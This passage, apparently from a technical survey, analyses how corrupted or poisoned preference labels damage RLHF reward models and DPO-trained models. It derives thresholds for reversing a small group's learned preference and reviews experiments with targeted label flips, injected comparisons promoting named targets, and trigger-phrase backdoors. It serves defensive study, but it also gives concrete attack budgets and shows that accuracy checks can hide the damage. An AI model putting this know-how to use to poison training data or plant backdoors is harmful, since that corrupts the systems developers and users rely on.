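| Zhou and colleagues, pessimistic RLHF | Sees the data, picks comparisons | Labels | Target policy | Policy: √ε/γ |
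| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Sees the data, picks comparisons | Labels | Every policy in the class | Policy: √ε/γ |
| SquareχPO, original analysis | Corrupts each label with probability ε | Labels | Target policy | Policy: e^(2R) √ε |
| SquareχPO, analysis by Weng and colleagues | Corrupts each label with probability ε | Labels | Target policy | Policy: e^(2R) ε |

These guarantees are upper bounds, and the papers prove less about lower bounds. Zhou and colleagues rely on a lower bound from offline reinforcement learning in which the learner observes rewards directly. In the linear version of that problem, contamination causes a loss of at least order dε. The bound also applies to learning from comparisons, because its worst case corrupts only the rewards and learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from rewards. The loss must therefore grow at least linearly with ε.

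The factor 1/ξ in front of ε is a conjecture. It matches the lower bound when coverage is as even as possible (ξ = 1/d), but Zhou and colleagues do not prove it for less even coverage. Under partial coverage, their upper bound on the policy's loss is of order √ε, while the lower bound is of order ε. They cite no lower bound for the factor 1/γ, although it appears in nearly all analyses based on the Bradley–Terry model.

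For SquareχPO, Weng and colleagues derive a matching lower bound of order ε from mean estimation. This lower bound applies to the regression step, in which the algorithm estimates preference probabilities. It does not show that the factor e^(2R) in the bound on the policy's loss is necessary.

Both 1/ξ and 1/γ are unavoidable when estimating the weights themselves under adaptive label corruption. Suppose 10 features each account for a tenth of the comparisons, so that ξ = 10%, and let ε = 2%. The adversary can then relabel 20% of the comparisons that test one feature. If annotators agree 70% of the time on that feature, this can produce a tie, just as for a single pair, so the learner cannot tell whether the weight is 0.85 or −0.85.

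In general, the adversary can shift the win rate for the least-tested feature by ε/ξ. This changes the reward difference by about ε/ξ divided by the slope of the logistic function, which is ε/(γξ) where the slope takes its smallest value, γ. The example has ξ = 5ε, so it meets the coverage condition of Mandal and colleagues, yet no method can recover the sign of that feature's weight.

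## What changes when the contamination sits in one group

When the annotators for a group of prompts have their own preference, only comparisons inside the group carry information about it, so the group behaves like a rarely tested feature. Whether the fitted model learns that preference correctly depends on ρ, the contamination rate within the group. The global rate ε matters only because it limits ρ to at most ε/w, where w is the group's share of the data.

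### Thresholds for a group

If the reward model fits the group separately and all its comparisons are equally clear, the thresholds for a single pair apply with ρ in place of ε. Multiplying them by w gives the share of the whole dataset that an adversary needs to reverse the group's fitted preference:

- w(p − 1/2) under adaptive label corruption
- w(1 − 1/(2p)) under Huber contamination

In the running example, w = 5% and p = 0.7, so the thresholds are 1% and 1.43% of all labels, or 1,000 and 1,429 labels out of 100,000. The second figure counts the false comparisons as part of the group's 5%. If the adversary instead inserts comparisons into a group that made up 5% of the clean data, the attack enlarges the group and the threshold rises to 1.96%. The adversary controls 2%, which exceeds all three thresholds.

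Turning the formulas around gives the largest group that an adversary with ε = 2% can bring to a tie.

| Honest preference p | Largest group, adaptive label corruption | Largest group, Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% of the data | 22% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 4.5% |

Many real groups are smaller than this. NVIDIA's dataset has about 2,435 Chinese comparisons. At p = 0.7, an adaptive adversary could bring them to a tie by changing about 490 final labels, or 1.2% of the dataset. The roughly 200 Dutch comparisons would require changing 40 labels, or 0.1% of the dataset.

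In practice, a group contains both close and clear comparisons, and an adversary can start with the close ones. Suppose that p is 0.55 for half of a group's comparisons and 0.9 for the other half, and that the model can tell the two kinds apart. Bringing all of them to a tie requires corrupting 22.5% of the group's labels, but bringing only the closer half to a tie requires corrupting 2.5%. Rose and colleagues found a similar effect in their attacks on linear classifiers. When they required an attack to misclassify a whole subpopulation, a few outliers often determined how much poisoned data it needed, so they required it to misclassify only half.

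Overall accuracy barely reflects the damage. In the running example, the model agrees with 70% of honest held-out labels in every group before the attack. After a full reversal, it agrees with 30% in the targeted group and 70% elsewhere, which averages 68%. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about one point, so a two-point drop could easily be chance.

Even that drop disappears if the test labels come from the same contaminated collection. With ρ = 40%, 70% of the group's recorded labels favour the worse response. The reversed model also favours the worse response, so its measured accuracy is 70% again. If evaluators know which group to test, 100 uncontaminated labels from it are enough to measure a 40-point drop with a standard error below five points.

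### Why no estimator can beat these thresholds

To prove that a cleverer estimator would face the same thresholds, compare two groups with opposite preferences, whose data an adversary can make identical.

In the first group, honest annotators prefer response A to response B 70% of the time. The adversary looks at the labels and changes each vote for A into a vote for B with probability 2/7. Each label is then a vote for A with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 1/2, so the group's labels are independent fair coin tosses. With 5,000 comparisons, the adversary makes 1,000 changes on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. A budget slightly above the threshold is therefore almost always enough.

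In the second group, honest annotators prefer B 70% of the time, and the adversary changes votes for B to votes for A in the same way, so the labels are again independent fair coin tosses.

Any estimator receives the same distribution of data in both cases, so it must favour A with the same probability s in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − s in the first case and s in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the estimator is wrong at least half the time. More data does not help, because extra coin tosses carry no information about the original preference.

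For a general p, the adversary changes each vote for the preferred response with probability 1 − 1/(2p), so it changes a fraction p − 1/2 of the group's labels. A Huber adversary, who cannot see the labels, must replace a fraction 1 − 1/(2p) of all the group's comparisons.

With a larger budget, the adaptive adversary can also hide the attack. At ρ = 2p − 1 (40% in the running example), the labels look exactly like those of a clean group with the opposite preference. A learner who distrusted the group's labels would also have to distrust those of every group with an unusual preference.

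The same argument limits precision below the threshold. At ρ = 10%, which requires corrupting 0.5% of all labels, an adversary can make 60% of a group's labels favour A whether 70% or 50% did before the corruption. The true reward difference is 0.85 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.42 in one of them.

The proof makes several assumptions, and an estimator can do better where one of them fails:

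- The rest of the dataset carries no information about the group's preference. A model with shared weights draws on the other groups, which helps only if the group resembles them.
- Both preferences are possible. A few trusted labels from the group would rule one of them out.
- The learner cannot link labels to annotators. If it can, and each corrupted annotator judges many comparisons, their voting records may give them away, as in Byzantine Spectral Ranking.
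- The adversary can spend its budget inside the group. Assigning annotators to prompts at random would keep ρ close to ε.

### The general error bounds inside a group

The published theorems for linear reward models imply bounds for groups, although they do not mention groups. The results below are derived from those theorems and are not themselves published.

Give the group its own block of features, which equal the usual feature differences on the group's comparisons and zero on all others. Let ξ_g be the group's own coverage constant, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x xᵀ over the group's comparisons, counting only this block. In the average over the whole dataset, the other comparisons contribute nothing to the block, which shrinks its eigenvalues by a factor of w. The coverage constant of the whole dataset can be no larger than the smallest of them, so

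ξ ≤ w ξ_g.

This holds even if the model also has features that all groups share, as long as it can represent a preference specific to the group.

Zhou and colleagues bound the contamination error in the weights by a constant times ε/(γξ). If the group's block contains the least covered direction, ξ equals wξ_g and the bound becomes

ε/(γ w ξ_g) = ρ/(γξ_g),

with the whole budget in the group. The global rate has dropped out, leaving the local rate divided by γ and the group's own coverage constant.

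Leaving out its unspecified constant, the published bound is close to the actual error in the running example. With one feature for the group, ξ_g = 1, and capping reward differences at 0.85 gives γ = 0.21, so the bound is 0.4/0.21 = 1.9. The actual error is 1.7, because the attack moves the fitted difference from 0.85 to −0.85. If the adversary spreads the same 2,000 labels evenly over the dataset, ρ is 2% and the actual error is about 0.1. The bound is still 1.9, because it has to hold wherever the adversary places its labels.

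A group with entirely separate weights allows a sharper version. The loss then splits into one part for the group and one for everything else, so the theorem applies to the group as a dataset of its own, with wn comparisons and contamination rate ρ. For ρ below 1/2, the error is at most a constant times

ρ/(γξ_g) + (1/(γξ_g)) √(log(1/δ)/(wn)).

The second term, the ordinary sampling error, is smaller by a factor of √w than the one we get by applying the theorem to the whole dataset. The first term now depends only on the contamination inside the group, so an attack on Dutch prompts would not change the bound for Chinese prompts.

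*Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) pursues this property for models that make predictions about people from many overlapping subpopulations, where one cannot just fit each group separately. Its guarantee for each subpopulation weakens only with the amount of corruption inside it. This protects the groups that were not targeted, but it cannot protect the targeted group once ρ passes the threshold, because the two-group argument applies there too.

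Zhou and colleagues' other bound needs no group-specific features and no coverage of every direction. Apart from sampling error, it limits the data-weighted error to a constant times √ε/γ. The mean squared error is then at most a constant times ε/γ². A group with share w contributes w times its own mean squared error to that total, so its own can be at most 1/w times as large. Taking the square root gives a group error of at most a constant times

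√(ε/w)/γ = √ρ/γ,

again with the whole budget in the group.

This bound holds for every group of share w at once, including groups nobody has identified, but it is much weaker. In the running example it gives √0.4/0.21 = 3.0, which exceeds 1.7, the largest error possible under the cap. An error of 0.85 would bring the fitted preference to a tie, and the bound stays below that only if ρ is below 3.2%. Yet we can tell by counting votes that the order does not change for ρ up to 20%. The bound contains a square root because the adversary may concentrate the contamination a second time, on a small part of the group.

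The theorem of Mandal and colleagues on trimmed maximum likelihood applies only if ξ ≥ 5ε. If no feature difference is longer than 1 and the group has d features of its own, ξ_g is at most 1/d. The condition then requires

ε ≤ w/(5d).

| Features specific to the group (d) | Largest ε for the whole dataset (w = 100%) | Largest ε for a group with w = 5% | Corrupted comparisons allowed out of 100,000 (w = 5%) |
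|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 4,096 | 0.005% | 0.0002% | 0 |

With 4,096 group-specific features, the theorem does not cover even one corrupted comparison. Language models do not have a separate block of features for each group, but any combination of last-layer features that varies mainly within one language or topic lowers ξ in the same way. The table shows where the guarantee ends, but trimming may still work beyond that point.

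### An impossibility theorem for local learners

Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility theorem for "locally dependent" learners uses the same idea as the two-group argument. The data come from k non-overlapping subpopulations, each with its own probability of a positive label. The learner knows which subpopulation each point belongs to and must choose one label for each subpopulation. It is locally dependent if it makes each choice using only the labels from that subpopulation.

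The theorem says that for any dataset of n points, an attacker can add at most n/k points such that every locally dependent learner that minimises classification errors returns its original classifier with probability below 1/2. The proof builds the attack as follows:

1. Find the subpopulation with the fewest points. It has at most n/k of them.
2. Add a copy of each of its points with the opposite label.

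No learner can determine whether the original labels or the flipped copies are correct. The two are exactly tied, so a learner that breaks ties at random keeps its original decision with probability 1/2, and one more false point makes it certain to reverse that decision.

The attack needs fewer added points as the data become more diverse, because when there are many subpopulations, the smallest is small. If the smallest has weight α in the distribution and the dataset has n points, fewer than 2αn added points are enough with high probability. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 points in five subpopulations, the smallest with a weight of 1%. The limit is 200 added points when calculated from the number of subpopulations and 20 when calculated from the smallest weight.

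When honest labels disagree, an adversary needs even fewer corrupted comparisons than these figures suggest. In the running example, copying the whole group with opposite labels adds 5,000 comparisons. But the better response leads by only 2,000 votes, so inserting 2,001 votes for the worse one reverses the group's majority. An adversary who can only change existing comparisons, the case that Yang and colleagues study, needs 1,001 changes.

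The theorem's scope depends on the locality assumption. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier work showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than data points satisfy it. Certain wide, shallow neural networks also do if there is not too much label noise. For neural networks in general, locality is a conjecture with some experimental support.

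Their experiments suggest that larger models are more local. They attacked two versions of a film-review classifier based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, adding two false reviews for every genuine one in each targeted subpopulation. Error on the five worst-hit subpopulations rose by an average of 6 percentage points when training updated only the network's last block and output layer, and by 30 points when it updated every block. For image classifiers, with one false image per genuine one, the increase was 33 points for a small network and 62 for a much larger one.

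Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons the theorem may not reflect practice. First, a learner may not make decisions for whole subpopulations. In their experiments, no subpopulation fell to 0% accuracy even when false points outnumbered genuine ones two to one. Second, the theorem covers only defences without human input. Someone could build a diverse, carefully annotated validation set to catch an attack, but would need to know which subpopulations an attacker might choose.

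TRIM, a defence that alternates between trimming and refitting as trimmed maximum likelihood does, can make the damage worse when the contamination sits in one group. In an illustration with logistic regression, each of three subpopulations had 20 genuine points, and an attacker added 30 false points to one of them. The model fitted the false majority in that subpopulation, so TRIM removed genuine points.

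On a face-recognition dataset, however, TRIM eliminated the damage to one subpopulation that had twice as many false points as genuine ones. The attack raised error there by 48 points without TRIM, while error fell by 2 points with it. A purely local learner could not recover this way, so the network must have used what it learned from other faces. But the benefit was unreliable. In another subpopulation under an equally heavy attack, error rose by 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it, even though TRIM was given the exact number of points to remove.

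### Massart noise

Some theoretical work avoids the problem by limiting the contamination rate at every point. Under Massart noise, the label at each point x is wrong with an unknown probability η(x), which may vary between points but never exceeds a known limit η below 1/2. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) describes an equivalent version in which an adversary gains control of each label with probability η. Massart noise lies between random flips and the agnostic model, in which an adversary can corrupt any labels up to a fixed fraction of the total.

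If the adversary is limited in this way, the correct label remains the more likely one at every point in a group, however small the group, so a majority vote gives the right answer with enough data. A limit on ε alone does not guarantee this for small groups.

For preference data, a "wrong" label has to mean one that favours the response honest annotators usually reject. The error probability then includes honest disagreement, which is already 30% at p = 0.7. The Massart condition keeps the error probability below a fixed limit under 1/2, so an adaptive adversary can corrupt less than 20% of the labels at each such comparison, which is the group threshold p − 1/2. The condition therefore assumes that the adversary stays below the threshold in every possible group. It also excludes comparisons on which annotators are almost evenly split, because their error probability can exceed any fixed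 limit below 1/2.

Massart noise describes careless annotators more realistically than random flips do, because some comparisons are harder to judge than others. It is a realistic model of an attack only if something stops the adversary from concentrating corrupted labels in one group, as random assignment does. If 2% of annotators are corrupt and each comparison goes to a random annotator, the adversary controls each label with probability 2%, and the error probability at p = 0.7 is at most 31.4% in every group. Weng and colleagues' linear bound for SquareχPO relies on an assumption of the same form.

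Even without an overrun group, variation in error rates can make ordinary fitting fail. Diakonikolas and colleagues study halfspaces, which classify by the sign of a weighted sum of features, as a linear reward model does when it picks the better response. They prove that minimising a convex loss over the whole dataset cannot guarantee a classifier even slightly better than guessing. The logistic loss used for reward models is convex. Their result is consistent with the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, which become uninformative when coverage is poor or the range of rewards is large.

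They also give an algorithm that works in polynomial time for any distribution of features:

1. Minimise a convex loss that penalises misclassified points in proportion to their distance from the boundary.
2. Find a region far from the fitted boundary where the classifier's error is at most about η.
3. Fix the predictions in that region and repeat on the remaining points.

The result is a list of halfspaces whose overall error is at most η plus an arbitrarily small amount, which can be far above the best achievable error. Suppose honest annotators never disagreed and an adversary flipped 40% of the labels at random in one group that supplied w = 5% of all labels. The true halfspace would disagree with only 2% of all labels, but η would have to be 40%, so the guarantee would be no better than 40%.

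Probably no general algorithm avoids this gap. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below a constant times η, even if the best halfspace is almost perfect. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on, is hard. It concerns worst-case distributions in high dimensions, where the learner does not know which points have the high error rate. If the learner knows the group, it can count that group's votes.

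## Measured damage to undefended reward models

Experiments on training without a defence against false labels partly test these thresholds. Most of these experiments flip labels at random across the whole dataset. Some target the flips at one topic, and others add new examples, which changes what the contamination rate means.

### Random flips

*Aligning to Illusions* reports two measures for reward models trained on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels flipped. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The reward margin is the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for a DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were flipped for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. Both percentages come from curves fitted to results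 at five flip rates between 0% and 50%.

Vote counting predicts a value between the two. A flip rate of 25% moves a pair's win rate halfway to 50%, which cuts its fitted reward difference by at least half, so the margin should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Anthropic's researchers agreed with this dataset's annotators about 63% of the time, which implies p of about 0.75 if both groups judged equally well. For such pairs, the predicted flip rate is 23%. Gemma's figure is above 25%, so the label statistics alone do not explain it. The paper suggests that larger models are more robust, but its two models also differ in architecture and training settings.

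Accuracy fell much more slowly than the margin. The table gives DeBERTa's results on 8,552 test comparisons, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs whose order changed | Share of changed pairs that the clean model had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 54% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 61% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 70% |

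Accuracy and the margin respond differently because accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, while the margin also depends on its size. Random flips alone only shrink the differences, but in a finite dataset chance errors also reverse some pairs, starting with the close ones. The test labels for close pairs are nearly random, so the new order agrees with them almost as often as the old one did. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the model's ranking reversed on about one test pair in nine, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because 6.1% of pairs became wrong and 5.2% became correct. Some of these reversals are probably not damage, since retraining on slightly different data can also reorder close pairs.

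A smaller margin does little harm by itself. Halving every reward has the same effect on the third step of RLHF as doubling the penalty β, which developers tune anyway. Reversed pairs do more harm, because they change which responses the training favours. To measure the effect, the author generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, picked the one that each damaged reward model scored highest, and rescored the picks with the clean model. The average gain over a random pick was 0.335 with clean labels and about zero with 50% flips. The damaged models' own scores for the picks still rose as the number of responses to pick from increased, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

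Even at 50% flips, where the labels contain no information, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. A reward model trained on such labels can therefore still push a language model in a consistent direction, in this case towards longer answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested random noise on graded labels. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, the predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, labeled on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their loss function uses the grades, so the results do not transfer directly to plain Bradley–Terry training. Replacing a label with a random one reverses the preference only about three times in seven. Replacing 50% of the labels loses as much signal as flipping 25%.

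| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The paper states that performance at 25% replacement matches the clean baseline, but this is true only on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, the score fell by 3.9 points, though part of that drop could be chance. A second experiment moved labels up or down by one grade. The model scored 80.8% when 75% of the labels had moved and 84.6% when all of them had. A one-grade move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, which helps explain why this noise did so little damage.

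Performance again fell most on difficult comparisons. At 75% replacement, the RewardBench score fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on the ordinary chat category and from 72.8% to 54.8%, close to chance, on the harder chat category.

A high share of "wrong" labels need not indicate contamination. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices. The annotator always chose the response it scored higher in one version and chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities in the other, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best true reward achieved by the small models' selections still grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% without noise.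 The fit describes the shape of the growth, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

This noise is the honest disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already assumes, so it averages out as the dataset grows, unlike an adversary's labels.

### Flips aimed at a topic

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) give both numbers needed to calculate a local contamination rate. They consider a malicious operator of a training platform who alters customers' preference data on a chosen topic. Their dataset has 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, of which 1,548 concern hate speech, so w = 25%. They flipped between a quarter and all of the hate-speech labels and trained two small reward models on the result.

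| Global rate ε | Local rate ρ | Accuracy of DistilBERT | Accuracy of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 6.25% | 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 18.75% | 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 25% | 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The accuracies were measured on the general HH-RLHF test set, so they reflect damage inside the group only indirectly. Entezami and Naseh flipped labels at random within the topic, including honest minority votes, so the threshold for reversing the group is ρ = 50% for any p. Both models had their largest drops in accuracy, 2.8 and 3.0 points, between ρ = 50% and ρ = 75%. A reversal should appear in this range, but the evidence is weak because only one accuracy is reported per condition.

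The size of the loss is harder to interpret. If hate speech also made up a quarter of the test set, and the clean model ranked it as well as everything else, reversing all the hate speech rankings and no others would lower accuracy to 57.9% for DistilBERT and 58.3% for GPT-2. DistilBERT's measured accuracy was close to this figure, but GPT-2's was five points above its own, possibly because the clean comparisons prevented some of the reversal. If the test set contained less hate speech, some of the measured loss must have come from other topics.

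Entezami and Naseh also scored 1,284 texts related to hate speech, and the contaminated reward models generally gave them higher rewards than the clean ones did. They then trained three sizes of GPT-2 against these reward models and scored the resulting text with the clean reward model. The scores had already shifted at ρ = 25%, which is below the threshold for reversal. A reward model that penalises hate speech less can change a language model's behaviour even if it still doesn't prefer hate speech.

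An adversary who controls the platform can reach such rates without recruiting any annotators, and annotators may not notice. In another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in only 18 of those trials.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared random and targeted flips at equal budgets in a dataset of about 102,000 comparisons collected for safety training. The targeted flips changed the comparisons most relevant to safety. The table gives RewardBench scores for a 1-billion-parameter reward model.

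| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

About 510 targeted flips lowered the safety score by nine points, while 5,100 random flips did not lower it. A 3-billion-parameter model did little better, with its safety score falling from 94.9 to 75.1 at 5% targeted flips. Its chat score did not fall, so a developer who tested only general chat would have missed the damage.

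Shi and colleagues do not report how large a group the flipped comparisons came from, so the local rate cannot be calculated from their results. The safety score of 71.8 is well above chance, so the attack did not reverse the model's judgement on safety as a whole. A complete reversal on 24% of the safety test pairs would produce the same drop, but so could a smaller change spread over more pairs.

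### Clear or close comparisons

The experiments give conflicting results on which labels do the most harm when flipped. *Aligning to Illusions* flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs at random, by smallest margin, or by largest margin. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 23%, little more than with random flips.

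The linear theory predicts the opposite. In a clear pair, the feature difference v points strongly in the direction of the true weights, so reversing the label should push the fitted weights back the furthest.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to language models with about 7 billion parameters, using 42,537 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Flipping the 25% of labels with the largest implicit reward margins under a clean model had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. These figures match the theoretical thresholds for a single pair, where a tie takes 25% adaptive corruption or 50% random flips at p = 0.75, the value implied by the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF. The match may be partly coincidence, because the study measured how harmful the model's responses were and did not test for a tie.

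Shi and colleagues compared their own selection method with this one. Flipping 5% of labels this way lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score to 77.7 and its chat score to 57.5, much larger drops than random flips caused. These results may conflict with the first study's because the two studies computed margins differently or because they used different datasets and models. Until someone resolves the conflict, the share of flipped labels and the size of the targeted group are not enough to predict the damage. Flipping the closest 30% of comparisons gives the same ε, w and ρ as flipping the clearest 30%, but the outcomes were very different.

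### Injected examples and trigger phrases

The attacks with the lowest contamination rates in this literature do more than flip labels. The thresholds for a group assume that it contains honest comparisons, which the adversary has to outvote, but an adversary who can add text can create a group with hardly any honest comparisons.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attack in which the adversary adds comparisons that favour responses mentioning a particular company, organisation or group of people in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1.0% of the total) and 2,000 to a part of HH-RLHF containing 44,000 (4.4%). The table shows averages over six targets and both sentiments for a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

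| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs | Target response scored above the one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Clean | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 4.4% injected | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Clean | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1.0% injected | 72.7% | 89.8% |

These figures are not enough to calculate a local rate, because the number of honest comparisons that mention each target is unknown. If the original data rarely mention a target, the model learns almost everything about it from the adversary. On the Stanford data, even the clean model usually favoured the target responses, which another language model had written, so the attack accounts for only part of the 89.8%.

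Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model repeatedly on its own highest-scoring responses. In 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, the model mentioned the target as intended increasingly often, reaching at least 10% of prompts. The adversary had also contaminated the examples used for the language model's initial fine-tuning, so this result reflects more than the reward model's weakness. A clean reward model selected few of the target responses until most candidates mentioned the target.

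An adversary can also add a trigger phrase to some prompts and flip their labels, so that the trained model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that about 212 such comparisons, 0.5% of their data, could make a DPO model harmful if the adversary selected them well. After five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's responses to triggered prompts at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.26 when the comparisons were selected at random. At 4% of the data, the ratings were 4.24 for well-selected comparisons and 3.43 for random ones.

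The 0.5% figure for attacks with a trigger phrase and the 25% figure for flips without one measure different weaknesses, so they are not directly comparable. Honest prompts do not contain the phrase, so the contamination rate among prompts that do is 100%, whatever the global rate. The global rate determines only how many examples the model has for learning the association.

In the same experiments, a smaller β made the trigger attack more effective, because it lets the model move further from its starting point.

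Entezami and Naseh also cite PoisonBench, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare language models' vulnerability to poisoned preference data.

### Global and local rates

The next table puts the experiments on a common scale. "All" means that the contamination was spread over the whole dataset.

| Experiment | Contamination | Global rate ε | Group share w | Local rate ρ | Outcome |
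|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Random flips | 16.3% (DeBERTa), 32.6% (Gemma) | All | Same as ε | Margin halved |
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Flips of the closest pairs | 30% | 30% | 100% | Signal nearly gone |
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Flips of the clearest pairs | 30% | 30% | 100% | Signal mostly intact |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Random replacement | 25% to 75% | All | Same as ε | RewardBench down 4 to 12 points |
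| Entezami and Naseh | Random flips within a topic | 6.25% to 25% | 25% | 25% to 100% | Overall accuracy down 1 to 7 points |
| Shi and colleagues | Flips aimed at safety | 0.5% to 5% | Not given | Not calculable | Safety score down 9 to 21 points (1B model) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Selected flips, DPO | 25% | No group | Not applicable | As harmful as 50% random flips |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Injected comparisons | 1.0% and 4.4% | Not given | Not calculable | Target responses preferred in 88% to 90% of tests |
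| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Trigger phrase, DPO | 0.5% | 0.5%, all from the adversary | 100% | Harmful responses to triggered prompts |

The table omits the study by Aouad and colleagues because its noise is not contamination. Among the experiments that flip labels within a topic, only Entezami and Naseh's allows the calculation, but they did not measure accuracy inside the group.

### An experiment that would test the group threshold

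Testing whether a fixed budget does more damage in a smaller group requires holding ε fixed and varying w. Shi and colleagues held ε fixed when they compared random with targeted flips, but did not vary the size of the target in known steps. Entezami and Naseh varied ε with w fixed at 25%, and they propose varying the topic's share as future work.

The set-up of Aouad and colleagues would suit such a test. Its annotator is a large reward model, so researchers know the true preference for every pair and can produce as many clean test labels as they need. They could build several datasets of 100,000 comparisons, varying one topic's share of the data, choose pairs with p close to 0.7, and corrupt 2,000 labels within that topic. The table shows the share of the topic's labels that would then favour the better response. A model with separate weights for the topic would fit this share as its win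 rate.

| Group share w | Local rate ρ | Win rate after random flips | Win rate after adaptive corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 68% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 66% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 62% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 30% |
| 3% | 67% | 43% | 3% |

In every row, a model with one shared weight would instead fit about 69% after random flips and 68% after adaptive corruption. A neural reward model should fall between these extremes, and its position would show how much the clean comparisons protect the group.

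Each contaminated dataset would need an uncontaminated version for comparison, because a reward model learns less about a small topic even when all its labels are honest. Each condition would also need several training runs, because Afsharrad and colleagues' scores moved almost four points in the wrong direction as noise increased. With 1,000 clean test labels from the topic, the standard error of the reward model's measured accuracy would be about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a reversal easily.

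A second series could keep the local rate ρ fixed by halving ε and w together. If only the local rate matters, accuracy inside the group should fall by the same amount each time, relative to the uncontaminated twin. If the model also relies on what it learns from other topics, accuracy should fall less in smaller groups, because more clean comparisons lie outside them.

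## Robust loss functions

The simplest protection against false labels is to keep every comparison and change only the loss. For each recorded label, let z be the fitted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let s = σ(z) be the model's probability for the recorded choice. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ(z) = −log s. Researchers proposed the main alternatives for DPO, where z is a difference in implicit reward, but the same formulas work for a reward model's scores.

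### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two methods assume random flips at a rate c that the developer supplies. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as if it had probability c of being wrong:

(1 − c) ℓ(z) + c ℓ(−z).

This is label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. Noise-corrected DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term and rescales:

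[(1 − c) ℓ(z) − c ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2c).

If labels flip at random with probability c, the rDPO loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the original label. Let z refer to the original label. With probability 1 − c the label survives and the loss is as above. With probability c it flips, and ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) change places. In the average,

- the coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − c)² − c²]/(1 − 2c) = 1, and
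- the coefficient of ℓ(−z) is [−c(1 − c) + c(1 − c)]/(1 − 2c) = 0.

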